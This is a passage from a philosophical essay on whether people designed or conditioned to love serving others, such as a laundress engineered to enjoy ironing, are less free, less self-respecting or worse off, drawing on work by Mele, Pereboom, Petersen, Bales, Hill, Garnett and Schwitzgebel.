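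The 1991 test and the later version can give different answers about the altered adult. She resisted by saying no before the operation, so the desire is not her own by the 1991 test. Under the later version, we ask her to reflect now on the desire's history, which she already knows and doesn't mind. A defender of that version who wants to deny that the desire is hers would have to show that the operation damaged her ability to reflect, but her makers were careful not to alter her intelligence.

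The designed person never lived through a process that she could have resisted, so she can only judge the desire in retrospect. Suppose someone tells her at thirty that a laundry company selected her genes because wages were rising. If she is so disgusted that she can never enjoy ironing again, the desire fails Christman's test. It passes if she is as untroubled as a pianist who learns that she inherited her grandmother's ear for music.

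Christman's test is attractive because it takes the designed person's opinion seriously. But her makers could have chosen genes that would leave her unbothered by how she was made. Her approval would then be no better evidence that the desire is her own than the altered adult's delight with her operation. Christman could reply that he did not mean the kind of reflection that a manufacturer fixes in advance. But the natural twin, who has the same easy-going temperament by chance, would be just as unbothered by her own history. If the twin's reflection is good enough, we need a reason to discount the designed person's.

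### The goddess and the neuroscientists

The designed person is close to a figure whom philosophers use in arguments about free will. Compatibilists think that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true, that is, even if the past and the laws of nature fix everything they do. Their opponents argue that a determined person is no better off than a manipulated one. In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), Mele imagined a goddess, Diana, who lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event to happen thirty years later. She assembles a zygote in a woman called Mary, atom by atom. She has worked out that it will grow into Ernie, a man with excellent self-control, and that Ernie will decide after rational deliberation to do exactly what brings the event about. The zygote argument runs as follows:

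1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote, Ernie does not act freely and is not morally responsible for what he does.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between Ernie's origin and the origin of any normal person in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe acts freely or is morally responsible.

Mele takes no position on whether compatibilism is true, but he presented the argument as a serious challenge to it. Ernie may be luckier than the designed person, because Diana gives him no desire he cannot shed. She gives him a normal set of desires and knows what he will do with them.

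Derk Pereboom's argument in *Living Without Free Will* (2001) uses four cases, in all of which a man called Plum murders a woman called White for selfish reasons. Plum always meets the usual compatibilist conditions. He endorses the desire he acts on, and he can respond to reasons. In the opening case neuroscientists control his states directly. Next, neuroscientists program him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In another version his community trains him strictly to reason that way while he is too young to prevent it. Finally, Plum has an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world. Pereboom argues:

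1. Plum is not responsible when the neuroscientists control him directly.
2. No difference between any case and the next is relevant to responsibility.
3. So Plum is not responsible in the ordinary deterministic case either.

Pereboom adds that the best explanation of our verdict in all four cases is that causes beyond Plum's control determine what he does.

Pereboom's cases correspond roughly to the four laundresses. Direct control is an extreme version of what happened to the altered adult, early programming matches the designed person, and strict training matches the conditioned child. In a deterministic world, the natural twin is like Plum in the last case. If Pereboom is right, none of the four is responsible for what she does, and neither is anyone else. This conclusion does little to help a critic of engineered willingness, who wants to show that the makers took away something other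 people have.

1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019) sets out a similar argument about Mele's Beth and describes the "soft-line" reply, which points to a difference between manipulated people and ordinary people in a deterministic world. Beth's manipulators altered her character without her consent, which nobody has done to the rest of us. This is a good answer for the altered adult, but it doesn't help with Ernie or the designed person, who had no earlier character to alter.

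Michael McKenna (2008) prefers what he calls a hard-line reply, which is to deny that the manipulated person is clearly unfree. He reads Pereboom's series in the opposite direction. He starts with the ordinary man in a deterministic world and does not assume that compatibilism is false, so it is an open question whether the man is responsible. If no difference between the cases is relevant, it is equally open whether Plum is responsible when neuroscientists control him. McKenna thinks any confidence we have that this Plum is not responsible weakens once we remember that he can deliberate, change his mind for good reasons and care about what he is doing.

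The hard-line reply is difficult to accept when somebody controls Plum's brain from moment to moment, because it is hard to picture the deliberating as his. It is much easier to accept about Ernie, because Diana acts once and never interferes again, and thirty years later he thinks his decision through as well as anyone could. The designed person's makers also acted only once, before she existed. So a hard-liner has a better case about her than about Plum under direct control, provided that she is as able as Ernie to reconsider what she wants.

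### The Person-o-Matic

Petersen reaches the same conclusion about designed people without starting from determinism. He imagines using his Person-o-Matic, which can build people from metal or human-like DNA, with almost any set of innate appetites. He then tries the buttons one at a time, starting with the least controversial.

One button combines a couple's genes and grows an ordinary baby in an artificial womb. This may be distasteful, but it is not very different from techniques that fertility clinics already use. Another button makes a person immune to the lure of tobacco or unusually fond of mathematics. Parents work hard to raise children like that and we praise them for it. People may still object that the machine's user has robbed the child of autonomy by building the desires in. Petersen's answer to that objection is the centre of his case:

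1. Over millions of years, natural selection could produce people who are born with no taste for tobacco and a strong desire to do art or science.
2. It would be very odd to say that those people had less autonomy than we have.
3. The Person-o-Matic could make a molecular duplicate of one of them.
4. If the evolved person is free and the duplicate is not, autonomy depends on how someone came to exist, even though the result is otherwise exactly the same.
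5. That is implausible, so the duplicate is as free as the evolved person.

The remaining buttons change only what the person loves. One makes someone whose greatest pleasure is other people's happiness, and evolution might have produced her too. Others make people who love looking after particular children, cleaning sewers, or folding laundry. Petersen argues that if a person designed to love sculpture is free, so is one who loves laundry just as much, because what someone desires does not affect how freely she pursues it. He concludes that the designed person is exactly as free as her natural twin.

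He suggests several reasons people resist this. They may be uneasy about anything unnatural, or they may confuse this case with the more familiar one of brainwashing someone who already wants other things. They may also imagine that the designed person cannot resist her cravings. He replies that a person must be able to reflect on her desires and reconsider them, and that Gandhi reasoned himself out of acting on his craving for food.

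Gandhi is a poor example here because he stopped himself from eating when he fasted, but presumably he was still hungry. He controlled what he did but had very little control over what he craved, and Mele's worry about unsheddable desires concerns the craving. Petersen concedes that the designed person might be about as likely to reason herself out of laundry as we are to reason ourselves out of eating and sex. If so, her freedom to leave resembles a hungry person's freedom to refuse dinner for the rest of her life. Her natural twin has the same difficulty, so this does not undermine the claim that the two women are equally free, but it does make it less obvious that both are as free as everyone else.

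Someone who thinks autonomy depends on a person's history will not find that dependence implausible, since she thinks the cases of Ann and Beth demonstrate it. Petersen also argues that if we learned that God had designed human beings, we would not conclude that we had never been people or that our purposes had never been ours. Similarly, breeders deliberately gave Labradors their love of fetching, yet the dogs themselves plainly want to fetch. And Beth's case is not a clear counterexample, because the dean destroyed something she had before, while the designed person's makers destroyed nothing. One can therefore condemn what the dean did and still accept the duplicate argument.

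### Whether duplicates can differ

Bales accepts most of this about God. He doubts that a creator would have impaired his autonomy by designing him, and he disagrees with Maciej Musiał, who argued in 2017 that choosing an artificial being's desires before it exists is enough to impair its autonomy. Bales objects to making someone a tool, but he thinks a maker can choose someone's goals and leave her autonomous if he has her flourishing in mind and gives her plenty of freedom to decide how to pursue it.

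His argument relies on Raz's idea that autonomy is partly a social ideal. Clear examples of people whose autonomy others have damaged include slaves, spouses in controlling marriages and workers with abusive employers. We cannot fully explain what is wrong in these cases by examining the victim alone, because part of the wrong lies in how someone else relates to her. So two women with identical minds can differ in autonomy, just as one of two physically identical banknotes can be counterfeit because of who printed it.

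Bales suggests that an outside influence on someone's desires is illegitimate, and impairs her autonomy, when it shows a lack of respect for her as an agent. Only agents can show disrespect, so physics and evolution cannot impair anyone's autonomy in this way. The laundry company can, if it designs a woman to centre her life on its customers' wishes because that is useful to the company. The designed person's autonomy is therefore impaired in a way that her natural twin's is not, although Bales would still worry about the twin's derivative desires.

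This is a consistent way to reject the duplicate argument, and it explains why people react differently to a designer and to a lucky combination of genes. But the banknote comparison may not fit. A banknote is genuine because it has the right source, whereas autonomy is supposed to be about governing oneself, and the designed person can do everything that her twin can do. If the company went bankrupt and its directors died on the day she was born, she would grow up with no master, and nobody would know why she liked ironing. Bales's account implies that her autonomy would still be impaired for her whole life, but it is hard to say what she would be missing.

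Bales has an answer, since he thinks autonomy has several dimensions. The orphaned laundress may have complete self-control and still lack independence, because she was given her central desire to suit somebody else. Bales thinks this is both a defect in her life and a fact about what her makers did. Someone who thinks it is only a fact about her makers can agree with Petersen about her freedom and still condemn the company.

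### Drives that nobody chose

Any theory that treats built-in desires as a threat to autonomy has to explain how ordinary people can be autonomous. Nobody chooses to want food, warmth or sex, and hardly anyone can stop wanting them. Bales admits that some of these desires probably count as illegitimate by Mele's standard. He replies that they are only part of a rich mental life, which also includes many desires that people can shed or have developed for themselves. The artificial servants he describes lack this independent mental life.

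The reply is weaker when applied to a designed human, where it would have to be that her wish to serve takes up too much of her life. Hunger leaves most things open, since hungry people can live very different lives, while the wish to serve settles what she does all day. However, many parents have a drive that is just as absorbing. They cannot stop loving their children, would not take a pill that made it possible, and spend years doing chores for them. We do not usually consider these parents enslaved, even though evolution gave them the drive.

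A defender of Bales will point out that evolution is not a person and wanted nothing from parents. To test how much that matters, suppose historians discovered that we all descend from people whom an ancient dynasty secretly bred to be devoted parents, because devoted parents produced more taxpayers. We would think badly of the dynasty, but few parents would decide that their love for their children had never been their own. They would have a grievance but no reason to feel less free, and perhaps the designed person should take the same view of the laundry company. Her position is worse in one way, because the parents' love is directed at people who matter to them, while her devotion is directed at whoever wants laundry done.

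### What people react to in manipulated agents

Philosophers often appeal to what we would say about Beth or Plum, and psychologists have studied how people actually respond to such cases. Most of the experiments concern whether a manipulated person is responsible for a crime, so they bear only indirectly on engineered willingness, but they help show what troubles people about manipulation.

Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, summarise several earlier findings. Chandra Sripada (2012) found that people judged a man in a story less free and less responsible for killing a woman if an evil scientist had manipulated him into it than if the scientist had never carried out his plan. Sripada's analysis suggested that they did so because they thought the killing did not reflect the man's "deep self", the kind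 of person he really was, and that the scientist had distorted the information available to him. Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw (2015) found that people blamed a group of workers less for attacking a village if the government had intentionally manipulated them into it than if its influence had been unintentional.

Adam Feltz (2013) tested Pereboom's four cases and found that people's judgements differed significantly across all of them, which challenges the claim that each case is relevantly the same as the next. He also found that people excused an agent less when the cause was a brain tumour than when an intentional manipulator produced the same effect.

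Murray and Lombrozo tried to separate these explanations in seven online experiments, with 480 American participants in each. In every story, a person or thing affects somebody, who then causes a death. In one of the six stories, a tourist at the top of a Manhattan skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee below. The drug gives the businessman a desperate desire to kill, so he jumps up and knocks a table into a man, Cedric, who dies. In the contrasting version, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman kills Cedric because he would rather kill someone than be scalded. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the businessman was morally responsible, acted of his own free will, deserved blame and caused the death, and Murray and Lombrozo averaged the answers.

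Ratings of the businessman and his equivalents did not change significantly merely because the earlier influence came from a person rather than an animal or object. Whether that person had acted intentionally, or had foreseen what his victim would do, also made no significant difference. Four experiments did find some effect. The ratings below are for killers who intended the death. The effect sizes cover each experiment as a whole, and are roughly the share of the variation in ratings explained by the change, after allowing for other factors.

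| Change in the earlier influence | Killer's rating before the change | Killer's rating after it | Effect size (partial eta squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human manipulator using mind control replaces an animal, object or robot | 5.74 | 3.52 | 0.25 |
| The manipulator intends the killer's action instead of merely foreseeing it | 5.83 | 5.47 | 0.02 |
| The manipulator also intends the death | 5.44 | 4.87 | No significant overall effect |
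| The manipulator bypasses the killer's reasoning instead of changing his surroundings | 5.42 | 3.63 | 0.13 |

The manipulator's intentions therefore had a small effect compared with bypassing. Among killers who meant to kill, the average rating fell below the midpoint of the scale only when someone had bypassed their reasoning. Murray and Lombrozo also noticed that part of the effect of intentions has nothing to do with manipulation. When the killer intended the death, people usually rated the manipulator as less responsible too, although the killer could not have influenced what the manipulator had already done. People seem to divide responsibility among everyone who wanted the same result. But bypassing reduced the killer's responsibility much more than anything about the killer reduced the manipulator's.

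Lost control is therefore the best supported of the three explanations. Intention must also matter, because the tumour in Feltz's study bypassed people's reasoning too but excused them less than deliberate manipulation did. The evidence about the deep self is disputed. Gunnar Björnsson (2016) reported in *Outsourcing the Deep Self* that neither a mismatch with the agent's deep self nor bad information accounted for most of the effect of manipulation. People mainly worried that factors outside the agent's control ultimately explained what he did.

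These studies have limits. Murray and Lombrozo excluded between 121 and 202 people from each experiment, mostly for failing a simple comprehension question or sharing an IP address with another participant. Some of the stories they used are also far-fetched. More importantly, participants judged how much to blame someone for a killing. They might judge a happy laundress differently, since she has done nothing that needs an excuse.

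With those cautions, the results fit the altered adult well, because her makers bypassed her reasoning just as the tourist bypassed the businessman's, but the designed person had no reasoning to bypass. People might be uneasy about her anyway, and Murray and Lombrozo's proposal may explain why. They propose that we hold someone less responsible for an outcome when it depends more reliably on another person's plans, and a company that wanted a laundress would have kept choosing embryos until it got one. The closest case in the experiments is Feltz's version of Plum in which the manipulators program him genetically. Plum's average rating fell below the midpoint when he was under direct control but not when he was genetically programmed, so on the whole people did not regard a man as unfree just because somebody had designed him.

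## Whether a willing servant can respect herself

Even if the designed person is as free as her natural twin, both women may have the wrong attitude to themselves. They routinely put other people's wishes before their own, and many people would call that servile however it came about. This objection does not require a theory on which autonomy depends on how a person's desires arose, because it concerns what the servant wants, not how she came to want it.

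### The deferential wife

In *Servility and self-respect* (1991, first published in 1973), the philosopher Thomas Hill tried to explain why there seems to be something morally defective about a submissive housewife, or an Uncle Tom who accepts a place beneath white people. This common reaction is puzzling because, if they sacrifice only their own interests, it is hard to see what right anyone has to complain. Hill suspected that people have duties to themselves as well as to others, and that a duty not to be servile would be prominent among them.

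In *Ghost-Written Lives*, Garnett quotes Hill's best-known example, a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and has sex whenever he is in the mood. When he can get a better job in another city, she moves there without giving her own friendships much weight. She loves him, but that doesn't fully explain her deference, and he doesn't defer to her about other things in return. She rarely forms interests or ideals of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his. She is "quite glad, and proud" to serve him.

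*Self-respect reconsidered* (2012) summarises Hill's diagnosis that a person can lack self-respect by failing to appreciate her equal basic rights as a human being, either because she doesn't know she is an equal or because she values that status too little. He argues, on broadly Kantian grounds, that if morality gives everyone the same basic rights, a person who respects morality has to take everyone's rights seriously, including her own. A wife who gives up her rights to spare her husband a moment's irritation treats them as worth almost nothing.

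The makers of a willing servant could easily teach her that she may leave, vote and sue her employer, and she could pass an exam on these rights. It is harder to tell whether she values them enough, because she never wants to use them. A happily married woman may never think about her right to divorce either, but if her husband began to hit her, we would expect her to remember it. If the laundress would go on ironing for a customer who hit her, she does not value her rights enough, and Hill's diagnosis fits her.

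### Wanting the laundry and wanting what the master wants

Bales thinks a servant whose desires all derive from her master's lacks self-respect, even if nobody mistreats her. She has to find out what her master wants before she knows what she wants to do. Bales thinks self-respect requires both believing that you matter and acting accordingly, and that someone whose every aim comes from another person's wishes fails to do the second. He considers this worse when the devotion is one-sided, so that her life revolves around her master while his revolves around something else.

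This argument does not cover everyone who enjoys useful work. Petersen's launderer, who loves fresh washing for its own sake, has no derivative desires. Suppose a customer tells her that he now likes his shirts crumpled. She will be disappointed and may try to talk him out of it, because she wanted to iron them. A woman who wants whatever he wants will put the iron away without regret, and will paint the fence instead if he prefers that. Bales accepts that his objection to what servants desire applies only to those whose goal is service itself. He has to rely on the makers' conduct to object to the creation of someone who simply loves laundry.

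Garnett defines the second woman's attitude as a disposition of practical deference, which means treating another person's wanting something as an especially weighty reason to bring it about, whatever it is. A robber's victim has to think in the same way. The robber's threat gives her a reason to do what he wants because he wants it, not because she thinks giving him money is a good idea. If he had asked for her ring instead, she would have had just as strong a reason to hand that over. Garnett therefore describes internalised deference as the internal aspect of coercion without the external one.

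This makes the designed person's case look much more like coercion than it does on theories of threats. She and the threatened servant both let someone else's wishes settle what they do, even though the designed person had no earlier will for anyone to override. But the likeness is in the servant's position, and we can't infer from it how she got there, since the natural twin is just as deferential and nobody coerced her.

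Garnett thinks that the deferential wife can still have some kind of autonomy. A woman who has always dreamed of military life may enlist and have to obey orders all day, but she is living the life she chose. Similarly, the wife may freely choose a life in which her husband makes the choices. Garnett calls such a life "ghost-written" and thinks it is worse in one respect than a life she would write herself.

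Unlike Bales's artificial servants, a human servant wants other things too. Suppose the designed person likes swimming and is fond of her sister. Whether she respects herself then depends on what she does when these conflict with her work. She treats her own life as if it hardly counted if she misses her sister's wedding because a customer wants a clean tablecloth. But if she tells him to wait until Monday, she seems to respect herself as much as most employees do.

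### Humans who serve ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines the memoirs of humans who serve ants and whose aims somehow match theirs. He uses the story to explore whether people could usefully direct an artificial intelligence far cleverer than they are. He argues neither for nor against freeing such servants, but his memoirs vividly portray people who are content to serve.

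In the opening memoir, a man is building a bridge for his ant colony when he hears that an anteater is near. He runs towards it with his spear, and he writes that killing it is of "far higher priority than my own safety". Afterwards he goes back to work deeply satisfied. These humans have never studied disease, and when the ants begin to die in large numbers, they carry on with their tasks, not especially troubled.

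Another memoir describes anteater farms that cover much of the land. The humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them, drop them beside the ant colonies and spear them, usually before the anteaters have eaten many ants. These humans love a task that was meant to help the ants, and do not much care what the ants would want. Similarly, a laundress who loved washing for its own sake might start spilling wine on the tablecloths so that she could wash them. Her makers therefore have a practical reason to give her the more servile desire for whatever her customers want, since she would then have no reason to dirty their tablecloths.

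A later memoir takes this to an extreme. In it, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides what ants would want if they could understand modern physics. The narrator, "a lowly ant spaceship engineer", has no time to study the theories and builds whatever the Council decides on.

Hill would recognise servility in the man who cares more about killing an anteater than about his own safety, and the man's satisfaction doesn't reassure us. But the story exaggerates what is wrong with service, because most people think a human being matters more than an ant, and because the bridge-builders have also lost the chance to develop science. A laundress is her customer's equal and may have gone to university before she took up ironing, so readers who are appalled by the ant story need not be appalled by her.

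### Why delight does not make up for it

In 2020 Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza proposed that people who create artificial beings deserving the same moral consideration as humans should design them to appreciate their own value and moral status. According to Bales, they were thinking mainly of servants who would give up their existence to satisfy trivial human desires. Their Sun Probe, an artificial person designed to want a fatal scientific mission into the sun, is a less clear case of undervaluing oneself, because science is a better reason to die than somebody's whim. Schwitzgebel and Garza also object to cases like this because such a being should be free to explore other values.

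Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, considers whether happiness would make servility acceptable. One of his examples is Klara, the artificial companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who would gladly die to make a disabled girl's life slightly better. Another is a talking animal in Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* that wants diners to eat it and, when they order steaks, cheerfully goes off to shoot itself. Schwitzgebel suggests that its eagerness may make the scene even more disturbing. If it went reluctantly, it would at least know that its life was worth more than a meal. Pleasure can compensate for pain, but it does not correct the animal's mistake about the worth of its life.

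Schwitzgebel gives three arguments that self-respect is valuable in itself:

- Imagine a being that does not recognise its own worth, then change it so that it does, altering as little else as possible. He expects readers to agree that this is an improvement even apart from its consequences, but admits that the argument has no power over anyone who disagrees.
- Most people think it is good to recognise the moral worth of others, and it would be odd to make an exception of oneself. Suppose you see a train full of passengers in a mirror and then realise that you are one of them. It would be strange to decide that this passenger alone deserves no respect.
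- Most moral traditions already value self-respect. Kantians think people must not treat themselves merely as means, the monotheistic religions teach that God made each person, and Aristotle counted proper pride as a virtue. Classical utilitarians are an exception, and Schwitzgebel expects to go on disagreeing with them, because they would probably approve of a world full of delighted servants.

He adds that the failure is a flaw whether it is innate or learned, so the natural twin has it as much as the designed person does. He thinks the blame belongs to whoever produced the low self-estimation, which would explain why we condemn the designed person's makers but only feel sorry for her twin.

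The mirror example does not depend on how the servant feels about her position, but it applies only if she thinks she matters less than the other passengers. A laundress might believe she is exactly as important as her customers and still like nothing better than giving them clean shirts.

Schwitzgebel allows for people like her. He describes Cam, who has cleaned up the student cafeteria at his university since graduating there in the 1980s. Cam enjoys playing a small part in the university's work and has never tried to get a more prestigious job. He reads in the evenings and rides his motorcycle through the desert at weekends. Cleaning tables does not make Cam servile, because he has his own reasons for doing it. Schwitzgebel thinks that a robot with a life like Cam's would refuse to give up its motorcycle just because someone wanted it, and would leave if working conditions became bad enough.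 Similarly, a soldier may be admirable for dying to save a child, but he would be wrong to die to save the child's left hand, or to spare a comrade a 5% risk of death.

The makers could therefore produce a laundress who loved her work and had as much self-respect as Cam. But Schwitzgebel also thinks that any person should be inclined to reconsider the values others gave her and to rebel if they oppress her. Makers who accepted this would have to risk the laundress giving up her work.

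### Nurses, monks and parents

Many people devote their lives to others without seeming servile. A nurse may care more about her patients than about her own comfort, and the parents of a new baby may do almost nothing for themselves for a year. If devotion were incompatible with self-respect, we would have to pity people we usually admire.

Garnett avoids this by distinguishing what someone wants from what is good for him. He imagines an elderly man who wants to move in with his daughter, although a good care home would meet his complex needs better. A merely obedient daughter takes him in because he wants it, while a daughter who acts out of love refuses if she is convinced that he would be better off in the home, though she takes into account how much the refusal will hurt him. Nurses and parents are usually like the loving daughter. A nurse who does whatever her patients want is bad at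 her job, and a parent who always obeys a toddler does the child no good.

Garnett also imagines a Doting Wife, who puts her husband's interests far above her own but will not help him smoke. He thinks her autonomy is intact, because otherwise devoted parents would lack autonomy too. Her marriage is unjust because both spouses look after his interests and neither looks after hers. If he doted on her equally, there would be little to object to. But two people cannot defer completely to each other, because if each wants only what the other wants, neither can begin to want anything. Garnett concludes that deference, unlike love, is inherently hierarchical.

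A company that designed a nurse to care about her patients' health would therefore not have made her deferential, though it might still exploit her by paying her badly. The laundress may be deferential, because crumpled shirts do little harm and she may care about what her customers want rather than what is good for them.

Monks are harder to classify, because a monk who has vowed obedience does many things just because his abbot wants him to. But he may have taken the vow because he believes obedience will bring him closer to God. On Garnett's account, he has then freely chosen a life with less self-rule, like the woman who joined the army. The designed person can also say she chose to serve, but her makers ensured that she would find the choice easy.

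### Deference that can answer for itself

Westlund (2011) argues in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar* that even someone who ranks her own interests second can govern herself. She does so if she holds herself answerable for her commitments, meaning that she feels she owes a reply when someone reasonably asks her to justify them. Suppose a friend asks the laundress why her customers should decide how she spends her Sundays. She is autonomous, however much she defers to them, if she accepts that the question is hers to answer and is open to finding that she has no good answer. If she thinks the question is really for the customers, she is not autonomous, and her deference is what Westlund calls deep.

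Westlund regards this answerability as a form of self-respect. She points out that Hill's wife takes pride in playing her role well, so in one ordinary sense she has plenty of self-worth. The philosopher James Rocha objected that it is strange to call someone autonomous when an obscure outside process has warped her values. Westlund replied that an answerable person is not controlled by such values, because she can review them, even if nobody has challenged her to.

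A laundress can meet Westlund's condition and still be servile in Hill's sense, since she may listen carefully to her friend and still undervalue her own rights. But her makers would struggle to meet the condition. Giving her clever replies would not be enough, because Westlund thinks that someone too confident in his arguments to imagine being mistaken is not answerable either. The laundress has to be able to lose the argument, and if she lost it, she might stop serving. Westlund is more tolerant of deference than Schwitzgebel, but neither would accept a servant whose makers had guaranteed her service.

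### Obsession and the need for status

Bales reports a different view from the philosopher Bartek Chomanski, who thinks the deferential wife's autonomy suffers because she is obsessive, not because she is servile. If Chomanski is right, a servant who did her work cheerfully and stopped thinking about it at the end of the day would not have this problem. Bales replies that obsession may sometimes impair autonomy but is not the wife's main problem.

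Other cases support Bales. A chess player who thinks about nothing but chess is obsessed, but nobody gives him orders. A wife who hardly thinks about her husband while he is away, but drops whatever she is doing as soon as he wants something, is deferential without being obsessed. Petersen's launderer has no master to be servile to, so Chomanski's diagnosis is more convincing in her case if her love of washing crowds out everything else.

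The argument may also depend on a human need for status. Our ancestors lived in groups where low rank could be dangerous, and contempt still hurts us, but a designed person who did not mind low rank might lose nothing by it. Carl Shulman has argued along these lines that concern for dignity is parochial. Bales takes seriously the possibility that he is projecting human concerns onto machines, but he replies that his objection to servitude does not rest on servants resenting their position. He thinks that sophisticated agency calls for respect in itself, and that a servant who does not respond to the value of her own agency fails to respect it, however she feels.

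This reply will not persuade someone who denies that agency has such value. But that sceptic also has to explain why the wife in Hill's example troubles us, since she is proud of her position and does not suffer from her low status either. If our concern for her is sound, people can lack something important without minding.

### Desires that adapt to a lack of options

Garnett notes that most women who enter unequal relationships in real life do so because social norms have left them with nothing better. Some of them come to want the relationships they would have ended up in anyway. Philosophers call such desires adaptive preferences. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster compared them to the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. The change happens without the person noticing, unlike a Stoic's deliberate effort to want less.

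Martha Nussbaum used the idea of adaptive preferences in *Women and Human Development* (2000) to explain why a government should not take poor people's contentment at face value. One of her examples is Jayamma, who carried bricks on her head at a kiln in Kerala for years while men moved on to better-paid work, and who accepted this as the way things were. Nussbaum judged people's lives by a list of central capabilities, including the ability to plan one's own life and the social conditions for self-respect. Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) defines adaptive preferences, roughly, as ones that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, that people form in conditions unfavourable to it, and that we expect them to give up in better conditions. As Garnett points out, Khader thinks such preferences can still be fully autonomous.

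The designed person's desire to serve is not adaptive in Elster's sense, because she never wanted anything that was out of reach. Her makers left her free to live differently but designed her not to want to. Elster also distinguished adaptation from manipulation by other people, and manipulation better describes what happened to the altered adult. The conditioned child is a mixed case, because if the people who raised her also hid other ways of life from her, she may be content partly because she did not know she had alternatives.

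The designed person does not fit Khader's definition well either. Even if a life of service is inconsistent with flourishing, she may have grown up in comfort, with good schools and kind friends, and we have no reason to expect her to change her mind if her conditions improve. The same is true of her natural twin. Nussbaum could still use her list to criticise the desire, whatever its origin, but she would have to show that the laundress lacks a central capability rather than merely declining to use it. Jayamma had no chance of the better-paid work, whereas the designed person could become an architect but prefers to do laundry.

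## Whether a contented servant is worse off

Jayamma's contentment did not show that her life was going well, and perhaps a laundress's delight in her work doesn't either. If engineering someone to serve makes her life worse, we could explain why it is wrong without a theory of autonomy or self-respect. A critic who argues this way has to say how good the servant's life is and what it is worse than.

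### How good her life is

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit divided theories of well-being into three groups. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists think it goes well when the person gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want them.

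A hedonist should think the designed person's life is going well, because she enjoys what she does for most of the day. The common objection to hedonism, that few of us would choose a lifetime of pleasant illusions in a machine, doesn't apply to her, because she enjoys real work, such as cleaning shirts.

Desire theories also imply that her life goes well, which looks suspicious because her makers chose a desire that was easy to satisfy. Parfit imagined injecting you with an addictive drug, so that you woke every morning with a very strong desire for another dose. The desire would become painful only if it went unsatisfied for an hour, and you would always have ample supplies. If well-being depended only on how many strong desires you satisfied, he would have greatly improved your life. Parfit suggested counting only "global" desires, which concern how a large part of one's life should go,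 such as most people's preference not to be addicted even if the drug were guaranteed.

This revision makes it harder to claim that the altered adult is no worse off, since her global desire before the operation was for a different life. Afterwards she prefers the laundry, and a desire theorist has to decide which preference counts. The designed person has always wanted a life of service as a whole, as well as each morning's washing, so even the revised theory implies that her life goes well.

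An objective list theory of well-being looks more promising for a critic, because the makers cannot raise her score just by changing what she wants. If autonomy is on the list and the makers impaired hers, she loses something. She does well enough on most of the other items, since she has friends, a sister she loves and time to swim. She may never achieve anything remarkable, but neither do most people. A woman who works in the same laundry only because she needs the money enjoys the job less. If the designed person's life is too poor to be worth creating, many ordinary lives must be too.

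The objection also depends on what the servant does. Petersen points out that makers could design people who love painting, proving theorems or looking after children, and nobody would call those lives unfulfilling because of the work.

### Higher and lower pleasures

John Stuart Mill was a hedonist who thought pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. He ranked the pleasures of the intellect, the imagination and the moral sentiments above those of sensation, and he thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. Petersen, himself a utilitarian, thinks an objection based on this ranking comes closest to explaining people's unease about engineered servants. He also considers a Kantian version, on which a life devoted to laundry is less autonomous than one spent pursuing many ends, such as wisdom and friendship. He regards the two objections as equivalent, since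 the complaint in both is that the servant could have had a better life.

Mill decided which of two pleasures was higher by asking people who had experienced both. Petersen replies that the designed person might see a good production of Shakespeare, do a load of washing and honestly prefer the washing, which would make laundry her higher pleasure by Mill's test. Mill actually relied on the majority of experienced judges, but that makes the problem worse, because the makers could change the ranking by producing more people who love laundry. A critic also can't call her pleasure low just because someone designed her to enjoy it, since by that reasoning a person designed to love philosophy as much as Socrates did would be a satisfied fool too.

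Mill's defenders can say that he meant the judges' preferences only as evidence of which pleasure is better. We trust a wine taster because we think the wine itself affects her opinion. The designed person would have preferred laundry however good Shakespeare was, so her preference is weak evidence about the value of either. This is a fair criticism of Petersen, but it is a problem for Mill too, because evolution and upbringing influenced the tastes of all his other judges.

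A launderer engineered to want to wash clothes need not choose between washing and higher pleasures. Petersen suggests that she might binge on washing and then turn to Shakespeare or Mahler for a while, much as people look for higher pleasures once they have eaten. If she does both, the contrast with Socrates is much less worrying.

### Whether human beings have a function

Aristotle's function argument, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, starts from the idea that what makes something good depends on its function. A good flute player, for example, is one who plays the flute well. If human beings as such have a characteristic activity, living well must consist in doing it well. Aristotle thought this activity was the use of reason, because we share growth with plants and perception with animals. He concluded that a good human life is one of reasoning and acting well.

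If living well consists in exercising reason, as Aristotle thought, someone engineered not to exercise it would be living badly even if she were very happy. This is a good objection to making the Deltas in *Brave New World*, whose minds the technicians stunted. But the person designed to want to serve is as intelligent as anyone else. She can work out how to remove a stain, and whether to believe what her sister tells her about a boyfriend. An Aristotelian who wants to condemn her design needs a more detailed account of human function, one that rules out organising a life around other people's wishes. Aristotle himself is unlikely to support this objection, because he believed that some people were slaves by nature and were better off with masters.

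Biology does not supply the missing detail. We can say hearts are for pumping blood, because that is why natural selection preserved them, but by the same standard people are for leaving descendants. Hardly anyone thinks a happy woman is badly off because she has no children.

The makers could also try to avoid the argument by denying that they had made a human being. Petersen mentions that belonging to the human species may require a certain evolutionary history, which someone built from synthetic DNA would lack. He thinks a laundry robot flourishes by doing laundry because its designers made it for that. A company could likewise claim that a synthetic woman, otherwise just like the designed person, flourishes by doing the work she was designed for. But it is hard to believe that two women with the same thoughts and feelings could differ in how well their lives go only because one has ancestors.

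### Worse off than whom

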